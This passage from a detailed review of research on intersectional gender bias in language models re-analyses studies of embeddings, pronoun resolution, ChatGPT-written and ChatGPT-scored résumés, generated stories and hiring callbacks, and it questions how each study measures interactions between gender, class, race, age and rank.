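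Both Llama 3 models gave more balanced answers when prompted in Spanish than in English or German, which is surprising because Spanish marks gender more often than English. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a model may give pronouns less weight in Spanish because speakers often leave them out, but they did not test this. Other possible causes are that the Spanish prompts used partly different host countries, and that sorting jobs into categories removes the difference between *limpiador* and *limpiadora*, the masculine and feminine words for a cleaner.

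Latxa was trained on Basque, which has no grammatical gender, but its gender bias scores were up to four times those of Llama 2. Both models answered in English, so the effect of prompting in Basque remains untested.

### Class and gender in word embeddings

Class resembles seniority more than ethnicity or country does, because it also ranks people. The Indian audit found that class interacts with caste but rarely with being a woman. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) studies gender, race and class with a method called FISE (Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction). FISE works on word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. The cosine is 1 if the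 arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The main analysis uses GloVe embeddings computed from 840 billion words of web text. FISE has five steps:

1. Choose target words, such as occupations or personality traits, and a set of words for each group, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent".
2. Calculate the average similarity between each target word and each group's words.
3. Subtract to get a position on each axis. For class, the position of "kind" is its similarity to the rich words minus its similarity to the poor words.
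4. Plot each target word by its positions on two axes, such as class and gender. The four quadrants then stand for rich women, rich men, poor women and poor men.
5. Count the words in each quadrant and compare their qualities.

To validate the method, Charlesworth and colleagues placed 143 occupations in quadrants and compared the results with US data on pay and on the workers' gender and race. For gender and class, the method put 47% in the correct quadrant. They call this no better than chance, but their test statistic is consistent with a chance level of 50%, which is too high for a choice among four quadrants. Random assignment with the same number of occupations in each quadrant would get about 27% right, so the method works better than they claim. For occupations with a clear profile, such as those with fewer than 30% or more than 70% women, accuracy was 70%.

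The embeddings also link gender to pay more strongly than the real data do. Only 10% of the occupations fall in the quadrant for rich women, although 21% belong there according to the real data. In the embeddings, the odds that a male occupation is well paid are 2.9 times those for a female occupation, compared with 1.4 times in the real data. With so few occupations, this difference could be partly due to chance. The link between gender and pay is an association between two axes, like the link between gender and rank in GPT-2's generated sentences.

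For personality, Charlesworth and colleagues used 100 traits, half positive and half negative. After they rescaled the axes to make the quadrants similar in size, the traits in each had these qualities:

| Quadrant | Positive | Warm | Competent | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich women | 78% | 83% | 78% | 74% |
| Rich men | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Poor men | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Poor women | 18% | 18% | 23% | 18% |

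Class matters far more than gender. The rich get traits that suggest both competence and warmth, whereas surveys often find that people see the rich as competent but cold. The traits in the quadrant for rich men are also more common words, occurring on average about 10,200 times per billion words, compared with 3,000 for the traits of poor women.

In the table, the gap between rich and poor on positive traits is 60 points for women and 42 for men. This 18-point difference looks like compounding, but its standard error is about 17, because the percentages imply that each quadrant holds only 22 to 30 traits.

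More fundamentally, FISE never measures a combined identity. It assigns a trait to the quadrant for poor women if the trait is closer to "poor" than to "rich" and, separately, closer to "woman" than to "man". It therefore cannot detect a stereotype that applies to poor women but not to poor people or women in general. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing two separately built axes may not suit theories in which intersectionality is more than a sum. Because FISE is additive by design, its results cannot be evidence for or against an interaction.

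They also applied FISE to BERT, using sentences that name all three attributes, such as "This is a rich Black woman". To place a trait on the class axis, they averaged the difference between rich and poor over white men, Black men, white women and Black women. Any interaction would appear as differences among those four numbers, which averaging removes.

### Links between gender, race and poverty

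In *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024) treat class as the outcome. They filled almost a million sentences, such as "In the property market, Asian people are often seen as", with words for poverty or wealth. Their score is the probability of the poverty words divided by the combined probability of the poverty and wealth words. In Falcon, an open model from 2023, the score was 68% for female terms and 53% for male terms. The gap was almost the same in Llama 2, 3 points in GPT-2 and almost zero in BERT. Beyond this association between gender and class, Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that combining attributes amplifies the bias. Their averages for gender and race make it possible to check that conclusion.

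| Model and wording | White men | White women | Other men | Other women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, labels | 34.1% | 40.4% | 60.3% | 67.7% | +1.1 points |
| Llama 2, labels | 39.4% | 46.2% | 58.9% | 66.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-2, labels | 55.3% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 63.0% | −0.5 points |
| Falcon, names | 43.6% | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.4% | +4.4 points |
| Llama 2, names | 42.9% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 51.0% | +6.3 points |
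| GPT-2, names | 45.2% | 45.8% | 46.2% | 50.8% | +4.0 points |

When gender and race are labelled explicitly, their effects almost exactly add. When names signal them instead, the effects compound somewhat, because being a woman raises the poverty score mainly for non-white names. Arzaghi and colleagues do not test these differences, and a few unusual names could produce them. GPT-2 identified the race associated with a name only half the time, which they consider no better than guessing, yet its interaction between gender and race is nearly as large as Falcon's.

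For individual terms, the combined effect can even be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. According to the full version of *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, Falcon's score is 82.5% for "Indigenous", 79.9% for "woman" and 82.6% for "Indigenous woman". Neutral terms such as "people" score 59.6%, so adding the two effects would give an impossible 103%. Adding them on the log-odds scale would give 93%, still well above the actual score.

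### Class and confidence about pronouns

The largest gaps by class and gender come from a grammar test. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models sentences such as "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR", followed by "The pronoun her refers to the". They then added labels, as in "the poor nurse". A model's confidence is the probability it gives the correct occupation minus the probability it gives the other one. The study compared average confidence for rich women, rich men, poor women and poor men, and reported the gap between the highest and lowest. The gap reached 0.40 in Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.18 between women and men on the same sentences without labels.

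This gap is a difference between groups and need not involve gender. If a model had a confidence of 0.6 for the rich and 0.2 for the poor, whatever their gender, the gap would also be 0.40. The study's example of a double disadvantage has the same weakness. Mistral's confidence that "she" refers to a mechanic fell from −0.07 to −0.24 when the mechanic was gay, but showing an interaction would require the same comparison for "he".

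The confidence measure may also exaggerate the gap. After reading about "the poor nurse", a model may complete "refers to the" with "poor" instead of "nurse", which lowers its score even if it has understood the sentence. Llama 3's results fit this explanation. On sentences where grammar determines the answer, adding a label cut its average confidence from 0.81 to 0.26, but its accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. The gap by class and gender on those sentences was 38 points in confidence and 7 points in accuracy. "Poor" is also an ambiguous label, because "the poor nurse" often expresses pity rather than poverty.

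## Age and experience: the résumés ChatGPT wrote and scored

Few of the studies of occupations tested for an interaction. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested for one between gender and age. They had ChatGPT write résumés for women and men and then score them, and found that a higher age raised men's scores more than women's. The interaction is statistically clear but small, at about 1.2 points out of 100 across a 30-year age difference. It could come from differences in the résumés ChatGPT wrote or in the mix of jobs, even if ChatGPT would score the same résumé equally for an older woman and an older man.

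### Gender and age in GPT-2 Large

Before turning to résumés, Guilbeault and colleagues looked for a link between gender and age inside nine language models. Their main analysis uses GPT-2 Large, the version that Honnavalli and colleagues used to measure perplexity. They took 3,495 social categories, from occupations such as "doctor" to roles such as "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. As in FISE, a category's position on a scale is the difference between its average similarities to two groups. But GPT-2 represents a word differently in different contexts, so the researchers compared each category with whole sentences instead of single words. For the gender scale, they wrote 50 sentences about a man, such as "he is a boy", and 50 matching ones about a woman. They did the same with young and old people for the age scale. They then rescaled both from 0 to 1, with the most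 female category at 0 and the most male at 1 for gender, and the youngest at 0 and the oldest at 1 for age.

Across the 3,495 categories, the gender and age positions have a correlation of 0.87, so one accounts for about 76% of the variation in the other. "Secretary" and "intern" are near the young, female end, while "chairman of the board" and "director of research" are near the old, male end. Eight other models, including Word2Vec, BERT and GPT-4, show the same pattern. In the US workforce, however, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.05 in 2023, too small to distinguish from zero.

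This is an association between two axes and not an interaction, because each category has only a gender position and an age position.

The correlation is also calculated across different roles, so it does not show that a model assigns women lower ages than men in the same job. If a model assigned an age of 25 to every secretary and 60 to every chairman, regardless of gender, the correlation would still be high because the model associates secretaries with women and chairmen with men.

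The age scale partly measures rank. For the earlier models, which give each word a single fixed representation, the words for old age were "adult", "senior" and "elder", and "senior" is also a rank. Similarly, a chairman is usually older than a secretary but also outranks one. Part of the correlation may therefore be the association between gender and rank that Honnavalli and colleagues looked for in the same version of GPT-2.

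The figure of 0.87 may also be inflated. In models like GPT-2, a few dimensions account for much of the variation between words, and this can make even unrelated scales correlate strongly. Comparing the gender scale with one that has little to do with gender, such as hot and cold, would show how large this effect is. The effect is unlikely to explain everything, because the pattern also appears in older models, where the effect is weaker.

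### Younger women with less experience

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model then available in ChatGPT, to write résumés for 54 occupations, from art student to chief executive officer. The model wrote 20 résumés for each of 32 names in every occupation, 34,560 in total, which allows comparisons within each job. Each prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills.

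The names came from *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), an earlier audit of résumés that GPT models wrote and rated. The 16 women's and 16 men's names were matched on popularity and on the age people associate with each name. Without this matching, a difference in age could reflect when the names were fashionable.

The model wrote a second set of résumés from a prompt that included no name and required it to state the applicant's gender. The table shows how women's résumés differed from men's for the same occupations.

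| Feature of women's résumés | Names supplied | Gender chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger | 1.3 years younger |
| Time since graduation | 1.3 years less | 1.2 years less |
| Relevant experience | 0.92 years less | – |

A third set of résumés had no name or gender. Résumés with women's names described younger people than these did, and résumés with men's names described older people.

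The direction of the age gap is more certain than its size. The regression behind the first column controls for each applicant's name, but every name belongs to only one gender. If each name has its own term, no variation is left to estimate a general effect of gender. Standard software then drops a term and may report the difference between one woman's name and one man's name as the gender effect.

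The published statistics fit this possibility. Dividing the age gap by its t-value gives a standard error of about 0.08 years in both columns. The first column uses 14 times as many résumés, so its standard error should be about a quarter as large as the second's. A correction for similarities between résumés with the same name could also explain why the two match. The data are public, so anyone could check by comparing the plain averages.

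A gap of 1.6 years is close to what people assume. In another part of the study, participants who thought mostly women did a job estimated its workers' average age at 2.15 years lower than did participants who thought mostly men did it. There is no exact real-world age gap to compare with either figure. Women and men in the US workforce as a whole are about the same age, but this may not be true within each of the 54 occupations. One of them is "professor", and women in American computing departments hold a larger share of junior posts than of senior ones, so they are probably younger on average than the men there.

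### A crossover in the scores

Guilbeault and colleagues then gave each résumé back to the model with its job title and asked it to score the résumé's quality and fit with the job from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, and in a regression controlling for name and occupation, each year of age added 0.04 points.

ChatGPT makes women younger in the résumés it writes and then scores younger people lower, which harms women indirectly even without any interaction between gender and age. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* calls this a self-fulfilling loop. At 0.04 points a year, however, being 1.6 years younger lowers a woman's score by only 0.06 points. The missing experience may lower it more.

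To test for an interaction, the researchers fitted a regression of this form to 37,060 résumés:

score = name effect + occupation effect + condition effect + b × age + d × (male × age)

The condition effect accounts for differences between the sets of résumés. "Male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, so b is the change in a woman's score per year of age, and d is the additional change for a man. The estimate of d is 0.04, with a t-value of 6.61, so a man's score rises 1.2 points more than a woman's between the ages of 30 and 60 (0.04 × 30). The 95% interval for this difference is roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points if each résumé is treated as independent. It would probably be wider if it accounted for there being only 32 supplied names.

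Older men scored highest, followed by older women, young women and young men. The table illustrates a pattern like this using the estimated interaction of 1.2 points, but the score levels, the separate slopes and the age at which the lines cross (40) are invented.

| | Age 30 | Age 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95.0 | 95.6 | +0.6 |
| Men | 94.6 | 96.4 | +1.8 |
| Women minus men | +0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

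The gender gap reverses with age: women score higher than men at the younger age and lower at the older one. An audit that averaged over age could find almost no gender gap. The single-attribute criterion would not detect the pattern either, because older women score above young women.

The crossover is easy to lose in a summary. The title of Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* fits the comparison with older men, but older women scored higher than young people of either gender. Young men scored lowest, as Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the pattern could still harm women's careers, because employers who used such scores would hire young women into junior jobs and keep older men in the top ones.

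The fitted scores in the published plot lie between about 94 and 98, so a gap of 1.2 points could decide who makes a shortlist. But the interaction reaches 1.2 points only between applicants 30 years apart in age, and applicants for the same job rarely differ by that much, least of all in these résumés. In the second set, the size and t-value of the age gap imply that ages within an occupation and gender had a standard deviation of at most about two years. For two applicants five years apart, the interaction is 0.2 points.

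### What the interaction could reflect

The scores do not show whether ChatGPT treats older women and older men differently, because it was scoring résumés it had written itself. The names changed what it wrote, and those changes could have produced the interaction between gender and age. Suppose gender has no direct effect on the score and each year of experience adds 0.2 points. If men's résumés gain 27 years of experience between the ages of 30 and 60 and women's gain 21, men's scores rise by 1.2 points more, which is the whole estimated effect. Guilbeault and colleagues report that women's résumés had less experience on average, but not how that gap changed with age, and their regression does not control for experience.

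*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that names change what GPT-4o mini writes. The researchers had it and other models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names and making every applicant 40 years old. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered word forms and trained a simple classifier to predict the applicant's gender. On GPT-4o mini's résumés, the classifier was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

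The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. This is a difference in wording, not qualifications, and English has fewer such alternatives. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, however, the model also invented the qualifications, so the résumés could differ in more ways.

According to Stanford University, older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés were based on the "same initial information" as women's. The prompts were identical apart from the name, but the résumés ChatGPT wrote from them differed.

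Swapping the names on the finished résumés and scoring them again would separate the two explanations. If an older applicant's score fell when a woman's name replaced a man's, the model would be responding to the name, whereas an unchanged score would mean the interaction came from the résumé's content. Either would be a bias in a product that writes and scores résumés, but hiding the names from the scorer would remove only the bias caused by the name.

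Differences between jobs could also explain the interaction between age and gender. The regression gives each occupation a single effect, so it does not allow the gender gap to differ between occupations. Suppose that chief executives are 50 and art students are 20, and that the model scores male chief executives 0.6 points above female ones but female art students 0.6 points above male ones. Age makes no difference within either job, yet the gap in favour of men rises by 1.2 points over 30 years, and the regression gives an interaction of 0.04 points per year.

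Ages varied so little within occupations that much of the estimate probably comes from comparisons between occupations. If so, the model favours men in jobs with older applicants, which may also be the jobs with more authority. That would be closer to Eagly and Karau's theory about leadership roles than to a bias about age. Letting the gender gap vary by occupation in the regression would test this with the existing data.

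The model's possible bias towards its own writing matters less. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) presents evidence that models scoring résumés favour those they wrote themselves over equivalent ones by people or other models. GPT-4o mini wrote every résumé here, so a uniform preference would cancel out when comparing women's and men's scores. But it could have pushed the scores towards 100, leaving less room for differences.

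### Job status and the age gap in images

The study's evidence about status comes from images. Guilbeault and colleagues had 1,002 Americans rate the status of 867 occupations and compared the ratings with the ages of women and men in Google Images. Men were more likely to look older than women in high-status jobs. This is a weak interaction between gender and status, with apparent age as the outcome. The correlation was 0.08 for rated status and 0.11 for both an official measure of prestige and median earnings, so each accounts for about 1% of the variation.

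The census gives median ages for women and men in only five broad industries. The images show men as older in all five, but the census shows women as older in sales, services and production, so the images distort the age gap in those industries. We can't tell from the census whether the images also exaggerate the link between the age gap and status, because it doesn't give women's and men's median ages for individual occupations. Men may in fact be older than women in some prestigious jobs that few women entered until recently.

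### Responses and later evidence

No direct replication or published critique of the résumé experiment appears to exist. *Nature* published a commentary by the sociologist Ana Macanovic alongside it. According to Nature Asia's summary, she sees the results as evidence that AI models actively reproduce distorted ideas about age and gender rather than merely inheriting them. Guilbeault and colleagues go further and say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. However, they did not measure the age gap in the model's training text, so they cannot show that the gap in its output is larger. The output gap of 1.6 years is smaller than those in their three sets of celebrity images, which range from 3.3 to 6.5 years.

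One of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) thinks the study's main limitation is that the causal mechanism is unknown. She also points out that the census data and the human participants all came from the United States.

Newer models have been tested on age, but not in a way that could reveal the crossover. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten of them, in 12 languages, whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then asked the reverse. On a scale from −2 to 2, nine models leaned towards older workers, mostly by less than 0.3 points (0.28 for GPT-5.2). The questions did not mention gender, and Guey and colleagues call for separate tests with older women and older men. The preference for older workers may depend on the task, since Bone,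 Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found that models choosing between applicants with fixed profiles tended to prefer younger ones.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's hiring pipeline, reports how often the agency shortlisted real female and male applicants of different ages.

| Age | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
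| 16–25 | 0.94 |
| 26–35 | 0.87 |
| 36–45 | 0.93 |
| 46–55 | 0.77 |

In the oldest of these groups, the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. The gap is widest there, as in ChatGPT's scores, but the agency shortlisted women at a lower rate than men at every age. The gap does not grow steadily with age. These rates alone cannot separate the effect of age from differences in the applicants' qualifications or the jobs they applied for.

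## Rank within a workplace: who is made the manager and who the assistant

Each résumé that ChatGPT wrote described one applicant, so the only indication of rank was the job applied for. Researchers can compare ranks more directly by putting a senior and a junior person in the same scene and letting the model decide which of them is the woman. Two studies do this, and in both, models give the lower position at work to women more often than to men. But when a third study asked models directly whether men or women manage better, the answers slightly favored women.

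### Who "she" refers to

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) gave two chatbots Italian sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, a manager and an assistant talk on the phone because "he" was late for the morning shift, and the model has to say who was late, though the sentence gives no clue.

The other pairs are a school principal and a teacher (the study translates *insegnante* as "professor") and a chef and a sous-chef. Unlike many Italian job titles, these do not change with gender. In the other four scenes, someone presents a proposal, runs into difficulties, reports an urgent task or is about to receive an award. Each scene appears with each pair of jobs in both orders and with both *lui* (he) and *lei* (she), making 60 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times on GPT-4o mini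 and 30 times on Gemini 1.5 Flash, for 3,600 answers.

They then calculated two conditional probabilities. One is the probability of the answer "manager" given the pronoun. For ChatGPT and the first pair, 292 prompts with "he" got a usable answer, and 275 of those answers (94%) were "manager". With "she", 9 of 300 were (3%). The other is the probability of "he" given the answer "manager". Of the 284 "manager" answers, 275 (97%) came from prompts with "he". This figure depends on the researchers having used the two pronouns equally often, so it does not measure the share of men among the managers ChatGPT would write about unprompted.

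| Pair | Model | Senior person named, "he" | Senior person named, "she" | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, assistant | ChatGPT | 94% | 3% | 523 |
| Manager, assistant | Gemini | 69% | 0% | infinite |
| Principal, teacher | ChatGPT | 32% | 7% | 5.9 |
| Principal, teacher | Gemini | 36% | 0% | infinite |
| Chef, sous-chef | ChatGPT | 62% | 11% | 12.6 |
| Chef, sous-chef | Gemini | 54% | 7% | 15.7 |

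The models almost always assigned "she" to the junior person, but the results for "he" were less uniform. In the school scenes, both models assigned "he" to the teacher about two thirds of the time, so Giachino and colleagues overstate when they write that the models constantly associate leadership with men. In all six rows, the models chose the junior person more than half the time overall, perhaps because being late or in difficulty fits a junior person better.

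The odds ratio, calculated here from the published counts, removes that general tendency. Let s and j be women's shares of the senior and junior posts, and q the probability that a sentence is about the senior person, whatever their gender. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the senior person is meant are

given "she": q/(1 − q) × s/j

given "he": q/(1 − q) × (1 − s)/(1 − j)

Dividing the second by the first cancels q and leaves the ordinary odds ratio between gender and rank. If women were 40% of managers and 80% of assistants, this ratio would be 6. Even if they were 5% of managers and 95% of assistants, it would be 361, well below ChatGPT's figure for that pair.

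Part of this exaggeration may come from how chatbots answer. A model that gives the assistant a 67% probability of being the referent may still answer "assistant" nearly every time instead of two times in three. The table would then show how often the assistant was the most likely answer, not how strongly the model links women with that job. The 300 answers behind each percentage also come from only ten different sentences, so the wording of a few sentences can change the result substantially. The published totals combine the sentences about an award with those about a late arrival, but the data the researchers released should show whether "she" is more likely to be the manager when there is an award.

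### What a pair holds constant

A chief executive and a nurse differ in rank, but also in field, training and kind of work, so a gender gap between them could come from any of these. When both people are from one workplace, the setting and the event stay the same, and rank is a likelier explanation for any gap that remains.

A manager and an assistant differ in occupation as well as rank. Many people picture an assistant's job as a woman's, and a model may call the assistant "she" for that reason alone. The teaching pair has the same problem. The kitchen pair isolates rank best because both people cook for a living, and the gap there is still 47 points for Gemini and 50 for ChatGPT. This is the study's best evidence that rank itself matters. The GPT-2 tests separated rank from occupation further by attaching "junior" and "senior" to the same title.

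Because the choice is forced, calling a woman the assistant also means not calling her the manager. The results therefore cannot separate a reluctance to see women in charge, which role congruity theory predicts, from a readiness to see them as assistants. They also measure an association between gender and rank, not an interaction.

### Half a million stories

*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* is a much larger study that leaves both the characters' names and their genders to the model. In 2023, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They call these base models, but all five are assistants in the sense used here. The study first appeared in 2024 as *Laissez-Faire Harms*, and that is still the title of an extended abstract in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics. The latest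 full text dates from the second half of 2025.

The 50 scenarios cover school, work and personal relationships, and each has a neutral version and an unequal one. In the neutral version of one work scenario, the model writes about an American software developer who builds a mobile app. In the unequal version, the developer mentors a new employee. Each model received each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

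Shieh and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. For each name, they calculated the share of people with that name who belong to each racial group, using Florida voter records and, for groups missing from those records, people with Wikipedia pages. They then divided each character among the groups according to those shares. A character called Maria adds 0.723 to the Latino total, because 72.3% of the Marias in the data are Latino.

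Their main measure, the subordination ratio, is a group's share of the characters in the lower role divided by its share of those in the higher role. Since each story has one character in each role, the ratio is roughly the odds that a character from the group gets the lower one. The middle columns of the table give the median ratio across the five models for the 15 work scenarios.

| Group | Men | Women | Women, if the two effects only add | Models in which they compound |
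|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.69 | 1.14 | – | – |
| Black | 0.69 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 2 of 5 |
| Latino | 1.46 | 1.77 | 2.40 | 1 of 5 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 3.75 | 1.43 | 3 of 5 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 2.79 | 1.27 | 4.61 | 1 of 5 |

In workplace stories, the models usually make white men the mentors and bosses, and they give white women the lower role slightly more often than the higher one. The gender pattern reverses in school stories, so the models do not always put women in the weaker position. They make white women the star student about four times as often as the struggling one (a median struggling-to-star ratio of 0.25), but they make white men the struggling student about twice as often as the star (a median ratio of 2.2).

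### Do the effects of race and gender exceed their sum?

The study reports no test of this, but its ratios make one possible. If the effects of race and gender add on the log-odds scale, each multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The predicted ratio for Asian women is then the white women's ratio times the Asian men's, divided by the white men's, or 1.137 × 0.863/0.688 = 1.43. The actual median is 3.75. For Latino women and women with Middle Eastern or North African names, the actual figure is below the prediction, so the two effects partly offset each other.

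These medians can come from different models, so the last column repeats the calculation within each model. The effects compound in 7 of 20 cases. Comparing percentages instead of odds changes only one of these, for Latino women in PaLM 2. In this study, the combined effect of race and gender does not generally exceed the sum of their separate effects, but it clearly does for Asian women in two models. Their odds are 3.3 times the prediction in Claude 2.0 and 3.1 times in PaLM 2. Given the published confidence intervals, chance is unlikely to explain these differences if the stories are independent. In ChatGPT 4 and Llama 2, Asian women's odds are below the prediction.

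Much of the result for Asian women comes from a single name, Priya. In the work stories, characters with that name have the lower role 490 times and never the higher one. Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2 produced nearly all of these cases.

The method may hide an interaction for Black characters. It divides each name among racial groups, so Sarah counts as 83% white and other groups share the rest. Names like Sarah and John are so common in the stories that the small fractions of them counted as Black can outweigh the few distinctively Black names, which pulls the ratios for Black characters towards those for white characters. Black men and white men have the same ratio, 0.69, yet characters named Jamal, the most common distinctively Black man's name, have the lower role at work 154 times and the higher role once.

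To deal with this, Shieh and colleagues also calculated ratios using only names whose association with a group exceeded a threshold, which they progressively raised. The study's most quoted figures come from these calculations, including a median ratio of 1,309 for Latino men as struggling students in Claude 2.0. Such ratios are large partly because the denominator, the number of times a name appears in the higher role, is tiny. For example, across all its stories, Claude put Juan in the lower role 1,380 times and in the higher role once.

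The prompts may cause part of the racial gap. The unequal version always introduces the senior person first and calls only that person American. A model may take this to imply that the other character is not American and make them a foreigner, as PaLM 2 did in a story where John mentors "his new Indian employee, Priya". The second character also needs a different name from the first, so if a model has already used the name it generates most often, it has to use one it generates less often. Asking for a story about an American new employee whose mentor is a software developer would test both explanations.

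Only six of the 15 work scenarios concern rank within a workplace, pairing people in the same line of work, such as a chief executive and a new employee or a dentist and a dental hygienist. The others include a doctor with a patient, a lawyer with a defendant, and a cashier who catches a thief. The ratios pool all 15, so they reflect power between characters in general, not just workplace rank. The stories are public, so anyone could recalculate the ratios for the six alone.

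### Asking models who manages better

BiasLab, the test Guey and colleagues used to measure attitudes to older workers, also covers management. The same ten models had to agree or disagree with the statement "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and with the same statement with the genders swapped. Each model rated each statement 30 times per language, again on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

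All ten models opposed the claim for men more than the claim for women. This lean towards female managers ranged from 0.18 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.51 for GPT-5.2, and it did not reverse in any language. The table breaks it down for four of the models.

| Model | "Men are more effective" | "Women are more effective" | Lean towards women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.00 | −0.98 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.82 | −0.89 | 0.47 |
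| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.72 | −0.94 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.17 | −0.80 | 0.18 |

These models rejected both statements. Guey and colleagues describe the answers to the second one as a partial endorsement of women, but this contradicts their scoring rule. Before averaging, they reverse the sign of every answer to the second statement, so that a positive number always favours men. For GPT-5.2 they print −2.00 and 0.98, which average to the published −0.51 only if the 0.98 already has its sign reversed. The model's actual answer was therefore −0.98, or "disagree". Llama 4 Maverick is the exception among the ten, with an average answer to the second statement that was close to neutral. Its overall score is unreliable, because the published −0.39 does not match its two parts, which average −0.62.

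GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed that men make better managers and disagreed, though not strongly, that women do. It treated two mirrored claims unequally, but the lean is only a difference in emphasis, because the model disagreed with both.

### Why judgements and roles can differ

Put this way, the BiasLab result conflicts less with the Italian one, because a person can consistently believe that women manage as well as men and that most managers are men. The pronoun test depends on the second belief. Without other information, a model's best guess is to assign "she" to whichever job has more women.

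The tasks also differ in how visible gender is. A statement comparing male and female managers is openly about sexism, which gives a model trained to avoid prejudiced answers clear cues. A question about who was late looks like reading comprehension, and the fair answer, that it is unclear from the sentence, conflicts with the instruction to answer briefly. Giachino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 strongly associated gender with occupation but did not necessarily write biased cover letters.

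The models' ages could also matter. The Italian study used small models from 2024 and Shieh and colleagues used models from 2023, while BiasLab included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models might resolve pronouns more evenly, or they might reject the statements and still give "she" to the assistant. Running both tests on the same models in the same language would show which is true.

How a chatbot guesses who a pronoun refers to can matter more to users than its stated opinions on women in management. An office program that summarises messages rarely needs to give such opinions, but it may often have to work out who "she" is. If it guessed as these two chatbots do, it would attribute a female manager's proposal to her assistant.

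## Hiring, pay and peer review: whether the gender gap changes with seniority

The story and pronoun tests show which gender a model gives the manager. Other audits present a named woman or man and ask the model for a decision, such as whether to interview them, what to pay them or how to judge their scientific paper. The audits also vary the level of the post or the person's standing. They do not consistently show women doing worse relative to men as the post becomes more senior, which role congruity theory would predict if it held for models. The clearest interaction in any of them is between gender and the prestige of an author's university, which is different from rank, and this result may depend on three papers.

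### Callbacks and the posted wage

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, the model had to choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", who had the same skills and background, for an interview. About 36% of the advertisements stated a salary. For these, the researchers compared the average wage of the jobs where the model chose the woman with that of the jobs where it chose the man.

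| Model | Woman chosen, man named first | Woman chosen, woman named first | Wage where the woman is chosen, relative to the man | The same, with equal callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1% | 100% | +22% | −57% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17% | 20% | 0% | −13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41% | 41% | −4% | −9% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61% | 80% | −15% | −9% |
| Llama 3 | 73% | 99% | +15% | +16% |
| Gemma 2 | 87% | 99% | −20% | −48% |

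For some models, the order of the names matters more than gender. Ministral almost always picks whoever is named first. Averaged over both orders, Qwen and Llama 3.1 favour the man, Granite, Llama 3 and Gemma favour the woman, and Ministral favours neither. These figures do not fit the study's summary that most models tend to favour men.

The wage columns (converted here from log points) are relevant to seniority because senior posts usually pay more. Ministral's +22% means little, because when the man was named first, it chose the woman for only 1% of posts, mostly ones where the employer had asked for a woman. For the last column, which avoids this problem, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi ranked the advertisements by the probability the model gave to "Ms." and counted the woman as chosen in the top half. By this measure, five of the six models tended to choose women for the worse-paid posts,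 and Llama 3 for the better-paid ones.

Here each callback goes to either the man or the woman, so a link between wage and the gender chosen is also an interaction between wage and gender. Suppose a model picks the woman for 45% of low-paid posts and 35% of high-paid ones. It then picks the man for 55% and 65%, so the gender gap grows from 10 points to 30.

But a gap that grows with pay does not necessarily grow with rank, because pay also differs between occupations. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. To separate occupation from pay, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used a program to match the text of each advertisement to the closest occupation description in the official US classification. They then gave every occupation its own term in a regression, so that they compared higher-paid and lower-paid posts within the same occupation.

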